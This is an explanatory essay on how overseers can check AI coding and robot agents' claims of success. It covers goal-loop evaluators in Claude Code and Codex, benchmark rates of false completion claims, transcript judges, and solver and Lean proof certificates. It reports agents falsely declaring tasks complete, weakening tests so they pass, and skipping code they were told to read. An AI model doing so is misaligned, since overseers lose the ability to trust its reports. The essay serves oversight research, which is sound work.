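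Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that the agent's output can show are met. A good condition has one measurable end state, a stated way to check it, such as "`npm test` exits 0", and any constraints that matter, such as "no other test file is modified". Without that constraint, an agent could make a failing test pass by weakening it. The user can also add "or stop after 20 turns", though the evaluator also judges this from the conversation. Claude Code itself halts the loop if the agent keeps answering the evaluator for several turns without using a tool.

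The second model makes the decision less dependent on the working model, but the working model still chooses what to run and what to show. Claude Code also lets users attach a script that runs after every turn. If the script runs the tests itself, it doesn't rely on the agent's account of its work.

### The working model audits itself

In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) reported on 30 April that OpenAI had added a /goal command to Codex, its coding agent. Codex keeps looping until it evaluates the goal as complete or uses up its budget of tokens, the units in which providers measure text. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* requires the model to compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as test results or benchmark output, before marking it complete. If the budget runs out first, the goal doesn't count as complete, and Codex should stop, summarize its progress and name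 the next useful step.

OpenAI's guide says that "the evidence decides whether it is done", but the model doing the work gathers and interprets that evidence. 60ke's *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析* reproduces the prompt that Codex inserts before each further turn. The prompt includes an instruction not to "redefine success around a smaller or easier task", a precaution that works only if the model follows it.

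The model in Codex can run a fresh test as part of its audit, which Claude Code's evaluator can't do. But if the model has misunderstood the request, it will probably audit its work against the same misunderstanding. A second model, like Claude Code's evaluator, has some chance of noticing the mistake.

The security company Trail of Bits uses both fresh models and stronger evidence to check what its agents find. In a joint project with OpenAI, it used Codex goals to look for bugs in widely used open-source software. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how every candidate bug in the Rust compiler had to pass two judges. The first checked that the bug posed a real security risk. The second, a different model, focused on a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the bug is real. A person then removed duplicates before anything went to the Rust maintainers.

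The engineers also noticed that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when they asked it to read everything. They built a tool that records which lines Codex has read, so that a program could check its claim to have read all the code. One of their worst goals was "find bugs in" a named project. It gave Codex no way to tell when it was done, and Codex kept running and reporting bugs with no practical impact.

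### Claims that a goal is impossible

An agent can show that a goal is met by presenting one successful attempt. To show that a goal is impossible, or that no shorter route exists, it must rule out every possible attempt. Twenty turns of failed attempts don't rule out a route that the agent never considered. A certificate could rule out every attempt, as later sections explain, but Claude Code's evaluator can return "impossible" without one. The evaluator gives a short reason, and Claude Code clears the goal.

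Sometimes the reason given for an "impossible" verdict is enough to confirm it. For example, anyone can quickly see that a condition contradicts itself if it requires a file to stay unchanged and also to grow. But for an open-ended goal, the verdict is a prediction based on the attempts so far, which makes it weak evidence that the goal can't be reached. If it is wrong, the agent abandons a goal it could have reached. The verdict is still a reasonable ground for pausing, because otherwise an unreachable goal could keep the agent running until it hits a limit.

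Codex has a more modest status called "blocked". In the first version of its `/goal`, the model could mark a goal complete but had no status for being stuck, according to *Codex /goal Implementation* (erbanku, 2026). A later tool description, in a post on the Chinese programming site CSDN, allows "blocked" only if the same obstacle has recurred in at least three consecutive turns and the agent can't make meaningful progress without the user or some outside change. An overseer can check the first condition in the log, but the second requires a judgement about what more work could achieve.

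Searching for bugs has the same asymmetry. A proof of concept shows that a bug exists, but a failed search doesn't show that there are none. When Codex reported "no bugs found", Trail of Bits treated this as an intermediate result and wrote goals that told the agent to keep searching. That seems right for large, complicated codebases, which almost certainly contain more bugs. But if the code had none, only a budget or a person could end the search.

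### How often completion claims are false

Several research groups have checked agents' claims of completion against the actual results. The share of failures that the agent reported as successes ranges from 3% in one set of tasks to 94.5% in another, partly because the researchers count different things.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. The agent ends a run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and a program tests whether the apps are in the required state. Of 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". This figure excludes two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish and 3,120 runs in which the agent wrote no status, so it is not the share of all failures. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama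 3, are also old by now.

Two robotics benchmarks cover much newer models. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 simulated tasks for robot arms, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi or finding a fake coin with a balance. An episode ends only when the agent declares completion, gives up, or runs out of turns or time, even if it has already reached the goal. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 25 tasks for a two-armed robot, with three attempts at each. Its agents finish by calling a function that takes a report and a true-or-false claim of success.

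| Benchmark and agent | Attempts that failed | Failures that ended in a success claim | Success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUIBench, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 30% | 82.1% | 26.0% |
| RUIBench, Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 70.9% | 21.8% |
| CodeActionBench, Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 15.0% | 5.3% |
| CodeActionBench, Claude Code with Opus 5 | 55% | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| CodeActionBench, Opus 5 with the benchmark's own control program | 51% | 34.2% | 26.5% |

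An overseer who has just received a completion claim needs the last column, and can compare it with the first to see how much less likely failure is after a claim. In RUIBench, Claude Code claimed success in 94.6% of episodes. It failed 30% of the time overall and 26% of the time when it claimed success, so the claim provided very little information. GPT-6 Astra's claims in CodeActionBench were far more useful. It failed 27% of the time overall, but 54 of its 57 success claims were correct, a failure rate of about 5%.

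The middle column can be misleading on its own. When Bai and colleagues let Claude Code write short programs for the robot instead of choosing one action at a time, the share of failures that ended in a success claim rose from 71.1% to 86.4%. But the agent failed less often, so false successes fell from 27 to 19 in 90 episodes.

Attempts that end without a claim further complicate the comparison. In 18 of its 41 failed attempts on CodeActionBench, Claude Code with Opus 5 ran out of steps or time before saying whether it had succeeded. Leaving out such attempts, as Advani did for AppWorld, raises the share of failures with a false claim of success to 48% for both Opus 5 setups and 18% for GPT-6 Astra.

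### Reaching the goal without noticing

Benchmark results usually don't distinguish an agent that reaches its goal and carries on from one that never reaches it. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a test that does. Agents move through simulated houses with only a first-person camera view. They aren't told whether an action worked, and they must end with a report such as "success", "fail" or "open". VIGIL measures both the share of episodes in which the goal holds at the end and the share in which the goal holds and the report is correct.

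Chen and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,000 episodes. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but scored 37.1% and 17.4% when a correct report was also required. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it kept acting, mostly moving around the house, until it ran out of steps.

A small difference between the two scores doesn't show that a model's reports are reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, the difference was only 4.1 points, yet its final report contradicted the true state in 69.9% of episodes. It rarely reached the goal, so it had few successes to misreport.

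For the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress towards the goal. The test can't show whether these models badly misjudged the situation or reported success simply to end the episode.

### Whether the agent looks again

Many of the false successes in RUIBench were avoidable. On the 23 tasks that Bai and colleagues analysed afterwards, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims, and Codex 92.1%, without looking at the scene again. When a fresh model judged the last camera images the agent had received, it recognized the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Codex's judge was the same model that had made the claims, so that model could often interpret the evidence correctly when this was its only task. These figures don't show how often the judge would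 reject a correct claim, which an overseer would need to know before relying on the judge.

Checking each action separately did not help. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of whether the robot had gripped or placed an object properly, and these agreed with the simulator's records 94.5% of the time. In 60 episodes per condition, the robot falsely claimed success 14 times without the checks (87.5% of failures), 13 times with them (81.2%), and 15 times when it also retried failed actions (75.0%). A task can fail even if every action succeeds. In one run on a real robot, Claude Code placed three dominoes, didn't check the spacing between them, and wrongly declared the task complete.

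The best evidence that checking the end result helps comes from a controlled experiment in *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026). Wang had software tools return false reports. A tool might report success when the requested change hadn't happened, or failure when it had. The experiment compared 144 pairs of runs with the same task, model and fault, in which only one agent could check the resulting state. The check reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.1 to 37.5).

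The benefit was 35 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus, 48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already worded its final reports cautiously enough to avoid these errors. Wang introduced the faults deliberately, so the experiment measures how much a check helps when a tool misreports but doesn't measure how often that happens.

### What the agent can observe

Checking again only helps if success and failure look different to the agent. Wang gives the example of a request that succeeds but whose confirmation is lost. If the request was a payment, the agent sees a timeout, as it would if the payment had failed. It might pay twice if it tries again, or leave the bill unpaid if it stops. A more capable model can guess better, but it can't be sure without a way to look up the payment.

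Chen and colleagues tested whether agents did better with extra feedback that told them when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. With this feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal 13.9 points more often and correctly reported reaching it 13.0 points more often. InternVL bumped into fewer obstacles, but its score for correct reports rose by only 1.5 points. For Claude Sonnet 4, false reports fell by 23 points while correct ones rose by just 0.9, partly because more episodes ended with no report. The feedback described individual actions, not the goal, so it mainly helped models that already recognized success when they reached it.

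False successes may also be less common when someone other than the agent can see the result. Advani studied 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a customer service simulation, with newer models than those on AppWorld. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. They made up 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check whether the problem was fixed. But telecom was the only domain of this kind, and something else about it could explain the difference.

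On AppWorld, false successes made up a smaller share of failures on harder tasks, falling from 88.2% at the easiest level to 70.1% at the hardest. Because these are shares of failures, hard tasks could still produce more false successes in total. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success averaged 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. False successes also made up a larger share of failures for Spotify (94.5%), where agents mostly look things up, than for Amazon (65.2%), where they have to place orders and make payments. Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when the agent has to change something.

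It's less clear why GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex both times, claimed success at the end of 70.9% of its failures in RUIBench but only 15.0% in CodeActionBench. The tasks and tools were different. RUIBench has separate commands for declaring completion and giving up, while CodeActionBench requires a report and an explicit true or false. Having to answer true or false may prompt the model to consider whether it has failed, but nobody has tested this with everything else held constant.

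Almost all of the goals in these studies take little computation to check if a program has access to the right data. The program compares a few database records or the positions of some objects, and it never has to rule out every alternative route. The high rates of false success therefore mostly reflect agents that didn't check or couldn't see the relevant state, not how agents handle goals that take a lot of computation to check. Checking the final state also can't catch every error, because an agent that cancels the wrong order will look up that same order and find it cancelled.

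### Judging from the transcript

Claude Code's evaluator is a *model judge*, a language model that assesses another model's work. Advani tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judges of agents' transcripts. Each judge scored how likely each run was to have failed. Advani measured these scores by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen run of another kind. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

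On tau2-bench, the judges' best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64. Giving them the full task specification didn't improve this. They tended to accept a run as successful when its closing message was confident, and the best result came from a judge given the transcript without the closing message.

On AppWorld the best AUROC was only 0.54, but the tau2-bench result is better evidence that these judges were unreliable. For AppWorld, Advani compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted, and asked the judges whether the task was complete. The right answer is "no" in both cases, so even a perfect judge could score about 0.5. The judges also saw only the sequence of calls to the apps, without the data that came back.

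A simple statistical classifier trained on word patterns in labelled tau2-bench transcripts did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If an overseer could review only the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms. Its AUROC also fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

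Both methods depend on how agents write. When Advani reworded honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the verdicts of both the judges and the classifiers changed in roughly 20–25% of cases. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the state of the environment.

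## Certificates for claims that nothing better exists

An agent that claims no shorter route exists has to supply the evidence itself, in the form of a certificate, because a program can't look this up in a database as it can look up whether a payment went through. The best-developed certificates come from solvers.

Many problems that solvers handle are *constraint satisfaction problems*. Each has a set of variables, a finite list of possible values for every variable, and constraints that rule out some combinations. Suppose the courier company has 50 parcels, three vans and a list of parcels that mustn't travel together. The variables are the parcels, the values are the vans, and the list gives the constraints.

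*SAT*, short for Boolean satisfiability, is the special case of constraint satisfaction in which every variable is true or false and every constraint is a *clause*, a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. A program can translate any constraint satisfaction problem into SAT. For the courier's problem, it would create 150 variables, one for each statement such as "parcel 12 goes in van 2".

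A solution is its own certificate, because anyone can check that it meets every constraint. But *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that when a solver answers "no solution" or "optimal", there is nothing to inspect.

### A refutation in two steps

A proof that no solution exists is a *refutation*. Philipp gives a small example with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
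4. not x or not y

With two variables, one could simply try all four combinations of values, but with $n$ variables there are $2^n$. A refutation instead adds new clauses that follow from the earlier ones:

- Clause 5 is "x". If x were false, clause 1 would force y to be true, and that would violate clause 2.
- Clause 6 is the *empty clause*. It has no alternatives, so nothing can satisfy it. Clause 5 forces x to be true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and that violates clause 4.

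Both steps use *reverse unit propagation*, in which the checker assumes the new clause is false, follows the values this forces, and stops when some clause fails. Once the empty clause follows, the original four clauses have no solution.

In a format called LRAT (linear resolution asymmetric tautology), with x numbered 1 and y numbered 2, the whole refutation takes two lines:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
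```

Each line starts with the number of the new clause and its contents, which are blank for the empty clause. A zero follows, and then the *hints*, which are the numbers of the clauses to use, in order. The older DRAT format (deletion resolution asymmetric tautology) leaves out the clause numbers and the hints, so the same refutation is `1 0` followed by `0`. A DRAT checker therefore has to search the formula at every step for the clauses that force values. That hardly matters with four clauses, but a real formula can have tens of millions. An LRAT checker doesn't search, which makes it small enough for researchers to prove it correct.

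Both formats also let a proof delete clauses it no longer needs, which saves a lot of memory. On one 491 GB certificate, Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, found that at most 0.20% of the added clauses were in use at once. Some steps may also add a clause that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, as long as it doesn't make a solvable formula unsolvable. If all three vans are identical, a solver can use such steps to justify putting parcel 1 in van 1, because renumbering the vans turns any other solution into one where parcel 1 is in van 1.

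### Twelve elements but not eleven

A question in algebra shows how differently the two kinds of claim behave. The logician Alfred Tarski asked whether eleven identities familiar from school, such as $x + y = y + x$ and $x^{y+z} = x^y \cdot x^z$, are enough to derive every identity about addition, multiplication and exponentiation that holds for the natural numbers. They aren't. Wilkie found a true identity that doesn't follow from them:

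$$(A^x + B^x)^y\,(C^y + D^y)^x = (A^y + B^y)^x\,(C^x + D^x)^y,$$

where $A = 1 + x$, $B = 1 + x + x^2$, $C = 1 + x^3$ and $D = 1 + x^2 + x^4$.

One way to show that Wilkie's identity doesn't follow from the eleven school identities is to build a *countermodel*, a finite set with its own tables for adding, multiplying and taking powers, in which all eleven hold but Wilkie's fails. The first, in 1985, had 59 elements. By 2001 mathematicians had one with 12, and by 2005 exhaustive searches had ruled out every size up to 10. *SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (Hajdari and Niederhauser, 2026) showed in August 2026 that no countermodel has 11 elements either.

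They also found a new countermodel with 12 elements, in 47.4 minutes. A small program can check it almost instantly by reading the three tables and evaluating the identities. Six of the eleven identities have three variables, two have two variables and three have one variable, so there are $6 \times 12^3 + 2 \times 12^2 + 3 \times 12 = 10{,}692$ equations to test, plus one case in which Wilkie's identity fails.

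There are about $10^{263}$ ways to fill in the tables for 11 elements, even if addition and multiplication have to be symmetric. Hajdari and Niederhauser translated the question into SAT, with variables for statements such as "3 + 5 = 7". The formula has 3,069 variables and 63.8 million clauses. More than 58 million of these clauses come from three identities, such as $x(y+z) = xy + xz$, which need a clause for every combination of $x$, $y$, $z$ and four intermediate results. They used earlier theorems about countermodels to fix the names of five elements and exclude many cases in advance.

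Two solvers that each run on many processor cores at once found that the formula has no solution, but checking one solver's proof was very different from checking the other's.

| Solver | Proof | Solving time | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gimsatul | DRAT, without hints | 21.0 hours | More than 50 days (projected) with one checker; another ran out of memory |
| MallobSat | LRAT-style, with hints | 7.59 hours | 50.0 minutes |

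Checking MallobSat's proof, which included hints, took about a ninth as long as solving the problem, and the checker was itself formally verified. So, provided the clauses correctly express the algebra, nobody needs to trust MallobSat. Gimsatul, whose proof had no hints, took less than three times as long as MallobSat to solve the problem, but its proof would have taken over 1,400 times as long to check. Most of that difference probably comes from the missing hints, although the proofs came from different solvers and Gimsatul's may have been longer.

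The two researchers also tried to count the countermodels with 12 elements. They found more than 500 that weren't just renamings of one another, but the search hadn't finished after two weeks. Each countermodel is easy to check, so it is certain that there are at least 500, but an exact count would also need a proof that there are no others.

### Proving that a route is the shortest

A certificate of optimality consists of a solution and a proof that no better one exists. For the courier's 187 km route, with distances in whole kilometres, the proof must show that no route is 186 km or shorter. If the agent can only rule out routes of up to 179 km, its proof still shows that the optimality gap is at most 7 km.

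For some routes, a short list of numbers can prove that no shorter route exists. Suppose four addresses lie at the corners of a square with 10 km sides, and give each address the number 5. The numbers for any two addresses add up to 10, which is no more than the distance in km between them (10 km along a side, about 14 km across). Each address is an endpoint of two legs of a round trip, so the trip must be at least twice the sum of all the numbers, or 40 km. The route around the square is exactly 40 km, so no route can be shorter. With 50 addresses and a depot, an overseer would need 51 such numbers and would check them against 1,275 distances instead of examining every possible route.

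Usually, though, no choice of numbers gives a lower bound as high as the length of the best route. Suppose there are two pairs of addresses 100 km apart, and the addresses within each pair are 1 km apart. The numbers for each pair can add up to at most 1, so the lower bound is at most 4 km, although the shortest round trip is over 200 km. A solver can fix this by adding the fact that a round trip has to cross the gap at least twice. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues recount that Dantzig and his colleagues used a more general version of this method in 1954, when they published an optimal tour of 49 US cities with a lower bound that matched its length.

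If the bound still falls short, the solver can split the problem into cases, such as routes that use a particular road and routes that don't, and prove a bound for each. This is *branch and bound*, and its certificate has to cover every case. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) proposes a format that flattens the tree of cases into a list of statements, which a checker can verify one by one. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), the solver SCIP can write certificates in this format, with an overhead no greater than the solving time. These certificates cover only SCIP's simplified version of the problem, because the format can't yet express the simplification.

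Proving optimality can take far longer than finding the optimum. The University of Waterloo describes a tour of 40,426 Japanese convenience stores that a specialist program found within sixteen hours. Proving that no shorter tour exists took about nine more weeks. The proof split the problem into 113,651 cases, and the whole computation used 43 years of processor time, according to the university's *korea81998 Computation*. Proving a tour of 49,687 British pubs optimal took 557,271 cases and 250 years of processor time.

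*Comb inequalities for typical Euclidean TSP instances* (2020) proves that, for typical sets of points in the plane, the branch-and-bound trees it studies grow exponentially with the number of points, and so do the certificates. Yet a University of Waterloo project has found a tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved it the shortest. The method must eventually fail on large enough instances, but the certificates can grow slowly enough at first that an overseer with a few thousand addresses is never affected.

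### Reasoning with sums

Clauses are clumsy for reasoning about distances and costs. *VeriPB*, a proof format and its checker, instead uses *pseudo-Boolean constraints*, which are inequalities between a weighted sum of 0/1 variables and a whole number. A proof can derive new constraints from existing ones by adding them, multiplying them by a positive whole number, or dividing and rounding. This kind of reasoning is called *cutting planes*.

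The rounding adds a lot of power. Suppose a van can't carry any two of parcels $a$, $b$ and $c$ together, so that $a + b \le 1$, $b + c \le 1$ and $a + c \le 1$. Adding these gives $2a + 2b + 2c \le 3$, and dividing by 2 gives $a + b + c \le 1.5$. The left side is a whole number, so it is at most 1, which means the van can carry at most one of the three parcels.

Counting arguments also become very short. If 51 parcels each need a van and each of 50 vans can hold only one, adding up all the constraints gives $51 \le 50$. By contrast, Haken showed that refutations of this problem must be exponentially long in *resolution*, a basic method for deriving clauses from other clauses. In *PBLEAN*, Szeider (2026) cites Haken's result as one reason for using cutting planes.

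*LeanCSP* (2026) compared the two approaches on this problem and on the *mutilated chessboard*, which asks for a domino covering of a board with two opposite corners removed. No covering exists, because each domino covers one white and one black square and the missing corners have the same colour. As the problems grew, the VeriPB proofs stayed nearly the same length, while the DRAT proofs grew exponentially and the runs timed out at moderate sizes. This growth is due more to how the SAT solver reasons than to the DRAT format, which allows short proofs of the chessboard problem.

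VeriPB has an extra rule for optimization. Once the solver has a solution with objective value 7, the proof may add the constraint "the objective value is less than 7". If the proof then derives the contradiction $0 \ge 1$, the solution is optimal. The steps before the contradiction rule out groups of solutions with lower values. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts, 2025) gives an example of such steps that fits the courier problem well.

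Suppose four extra vans cost 3, 5, 5 and 6 units, and the best plan so far costs 7. A promise of morning deliveries in the north needs van 1 or van 2, and the same promise in the south needs van 3 or van 4. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the company hires van $i$. Let $n$ be 1 if it makes *no* promise in the north, and $s$ be 1 if it makes none in the south. Then

$$n + x_1 + x_2 \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad s + x_3 + x_4 \ge 1.$$

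Multiplying the northern constraint by 3 and the southern one by 5, and adding them, gives

$$3n + 5s + 3x_1 + 3x_2 + 5x_3 + 5x_4 \ge 8.$$

A cheaper plan can spend at most 6 on vans, so the last four terms add up to at most 6. That leaves $3n + 5s \ge 2$. Dividing by 5 and rounding every number up gives $n + s \ge 1$, so no cheaper plan can include both promises. The solver can now skip all plans that include both, and the checker can confirm this with a little arithmetic.

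Szeider's *PBLEAN* shows how much the two parts of an optimality certificate can differ in size. One of its problems is to find the largest set of points in a 101-point network such that no two points in the set are linked. The answer is five. To show that five is possible, it's enough to list the points and check that none of the ten pairs is linked. The proof that six is impossible has 62,924 lines. The solver took 29 seconds to find it, and the checker, running inside the proof language Lean, took 200 seconds to verify it.

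### The price of keeping a record

A certificate is a record of the solver's reasoning, so the solver has to write it while it works, which is called *proof logging*. If an agent runs a solver with proof logging off and the overseer later asks for evidence, the agent will generally have to solve the problem again.

Vandesande and colleagues measured the overhead for *MaxSAT*, the version of SAT that asks for an optimal solution. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) did the same for a solver based on another search method. Both studies used VeriPB and allowed ten hours to check each proof.

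| | Vandesande and colleagues | *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations* |
|---|---|---|
| Median extra solving time | 19% | 10.7% |
| Slowdown at the 90th percentile | 4.61 times | 2 times |
| Proofs checked within the limit | 485 of 695 | 712 of 741 |
| Median checking time, relative to solving | 42.94 times | 5.88 times |

Writing the proofs usually took little time, but checking them took much longer than solving the problems. Vandesande and colleagues consider their checking times too long for practical use. They suggest adding hints because their proofs, like DRAT proofs, omit many steps that the checker must then derive. An overseer with less computing power than the agent gains little from a certificate that takes 43 times as long to check as the problem took to solve.

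In the hitting-set experiments, proof logging exposed errors that would otherwise have looked like correct results. Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, wrongly reported optimality nine times across four problems, and a version of SCIP designed for exact arithmetic gave four wrong results.

### Certificates for optimal plans

To certify that a plan is optimal, a planner has to show that no cheaper sequence of actions reaches the goal. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, take over five requirements for such certificates from earlier work by Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson. Two of them are soundness and completeness. The other three are:

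- *Efficient generation*: producing the certificate adds at most a polynomial amount of work to the planner's own.
- *Efficient verification*: the time to check it is polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate together.
- *Generality*: many different planning algorithms can produce it.

Earlier proposals met only some of these. One rewrote the planning task in a form that could be exponentially larger. Another worked poorly with planners that estimate the remaining cost by reasoning backwards from the goal.

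Dold and colleagues base their certificate on an *invariant*, a statement about the current state and the cost so far that stays true whatever the agent does. Imagine a road with stops numbered 0 to 4. The van starts at stop 0 and has to reach stop 4, and each action costs 1 and moves it by one stop. A suitable invariant is "the cost so far is at least the number of the current stop". The certificate then has to prove three things:

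- The invariant holds at the start, where both numbers are 0.
- No action can break it, because each action adds 1 to the cost and at most 1 to the stop number.
- At the goal, it implies a cost of at least 4.

So no plan costs less than 4, and the proof doesn't have to list any plans. In the general version, the invariant and the three proofs consist of pseudo-Boolean constraints that VeriPB can check. A separate program confirms that the plan works and adds up its cost.

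As a test case, Dold and colleagues adapted A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* records the states it has explored and the lowest-cost known path to each. For unexplored states, it uses a *heuristic*, here an estimate of the remaining cost that never exceeds the true value. The invariant covers the explored states at the costs A\* found, and the unexplored states from which, according to the heuristic, the cost of reaching the goal is too high. The optimal cost is known only when the search finishes, so the planner writes placeholders into the log and fills them in at the end.

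According to their analysis, logging increases the running time of A\* by at most a constant factor, provided that logging the heuristic's reasoning also slows the heuristic by at most a constant factor. They show that two common heuristics meet this condition. It is still a conjecture that the method extends to most other planners.

These certificates don't remove the worst-case difficulty of checking that a plan is optimal, because verification is efficient only relative to the certificate's length. If A\* has to explore a billion states, the certificate has to cover all of them, and the overseer has to read it.

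### How long certificates get

Better formats can shorten many certificates, but probably no format makes all of them short. Suppose every SAT formula without a solution had a refutation no longer than some fixed power of the formula's length, and a program could check it in polynomial time. Then recognizing formulas without a solution would be in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that can be checked quickly. Since this problem is coNP-complete, NP and coNP would be equal. Most complexity theorists expect them to differ. If they do, then in every format some true claims have no short certificate.

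Like P ≠ NP, this is unproven, and it doesn't identify which claims lack short certificates. But mathematicians have proved limits on specific methods. For example, resolution takes exponentially many steps to prove that dominoes can't tile the mutilated chessboard, and this result relies on no unproven assumption.

Solvers often write proofs with hundreds of millions of steps, and the largest are far bigger. In 2016, Heule and colleagues reported a proof of almost 200 terabytes for a theorem about colouring the whole numbers so that no Pythagorean triple has a single colour. Few people can store or distribute a file of that size. Szeider notes that others could have repeated the computation from a 68 GB archive, but that a link to it was dead by August 2026.

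Szeider's tool checks the certificate while the solver is still running, instead of storing it. In its largest test, it checked 174 terabytes of proofs for the *empty hexagon theorem*, according to which any 30 points in the plane with no three on a line include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. But anyone who wants to recheck the result has to rerun the solver.

Checking the hexagon proofs took an estimated 21% of the processor time that solving did. The proofs of a theorem about number sequences totaled 25.9 terabytes, and solving took 4,045 hours of processor time while checking took 1,087. With a certificate like this, an overseer doesn't have to trust the solver, but it doesn't help much if the overseer has only a thousandth of the agent's computing power.

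### Proving a lemma once

Many of these proofs are long because they repeat the same argument with different variables. A mathematician who needs an argument for every row of a chessboard proves it once as a lemma, but in a DRAT proof the argument has to be written out again for each row. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) introduces an extended format with reusable lemmas, and a program that translates proofs in that format into ordinary DRAT so that existing checkers can read them.

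To avoid copying out the lemma's proof for every use, which would make the translation as long as before, the program collects all the places where the proof applies the lemma and puts them in order. It then introduces new variables that stand for the first place where the lemma's conclusion fails, if there is one. The lemma's proof, written out once for these variables, shows that the conclusion holds there, so there is no first failure and the lemma holds everywhere the proof applies it.

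One of Bryant and colleagues' tests concerns colouring a 10 × 10 board with ten colours so that a queen can't move between two squares of the same colour. This is impossible, but a leading SAT solver couldn't prove it within an hour. In any such colouring, every row, column and long diagonal would have to contain all ten colours. Bryant and colleagues proved this with a single lemma applied 22 times. Deriving these facts took 9,773 steps, compared with 427,240 if the proof repeated the argument for each one. With the facts added, the solver finished in 12.5 seconds, and checking the complete proof took 11 seconds.

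The savings in proof length were also large for the mutilated chessboard. On a 20 × 20 board, the SAT solver Kissat produced a proof of more than 65 million clauses. A proof that counts the squares column by column stays below a million clauses up to a board size of 140, and adding lemmas raises that limit to 384. Beyond a board size of about 380, the proofs with lemmas are shorter than the formula they refute.

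Even so, Bryant and colleagues could check these proofs only for boards up to size 420. On larger boards, the standard DRAT checker took more than 30,000 seconds, because the translated proofs have no hints and the checker must search for the clauses that justify each step. They expect their program could write proofs directly in LRAT, which includes those hints and would remove the search. Finding the lemmas is a harder problem. In all of these tests, people worked out which argument to reuse, and Bryant and colleagues leave it to future work to have solvers discover the repeated patterns themselves.

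## What an accepted proof leaves unchecked

Solver certificates cover finite problems, such as a map with 50 addresses or a set of tables with 11 elements. An agent that claims something about every whole number, or about what a program does on every input, needs more general evidence, such as a *formal proof*, in which each step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules of logic. The overseer can check every step with a program called a *proof assistant*.

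Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). When Lean accepts a proof, the overseer can still doubt whether Lean itself is reliable and whether the theorem is the one they wanted. If the proof is very long, they may not be able to run Lean on it at all.

### How Lean checks a proof

Programming languages give each value a *type*, such as "whole number" or "list of addresses", and reject a program that puts a list where a number should go. Lean uses the same mechanism for logic. Each mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of it is a program of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean checks a proof by checking that the program has the right type.

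People rarely write these programs by hand. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that the user types *tactics*, commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases", and Lean uses them to build the full program, the *proof term*. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, then checks the proof term. The tactics can be complicated and even buggy, because the kernel should reject a bad proof term wherever it came from. An LRAT checker protects an overseer from a faulty SAT solver in the same way.

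In Lean, an author can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, or add an assumption as a new axiom. An overseer can easily find both with a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. It also builds on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, whose contributors review one another's work.

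In September 2026, Anthropic released a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how a team of Claude agents produced the formal version in 11 days. The formal proof has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib. People wrote only one line of the Lean, the statement of the goal.

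Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes agents working on Prove2Me, a platform that split the proof into about 30,000 statements and checked each one separately, assuming the statements it relied on. When the last one passed, the platform marked the whole theorem as proved. One agent still told the team to say "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Separate checks could have missed problems such as a circle of statements that each relied on the next. The team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems in the final proof and built them as a single project, which would have failed if any gap or extra axiom remained.

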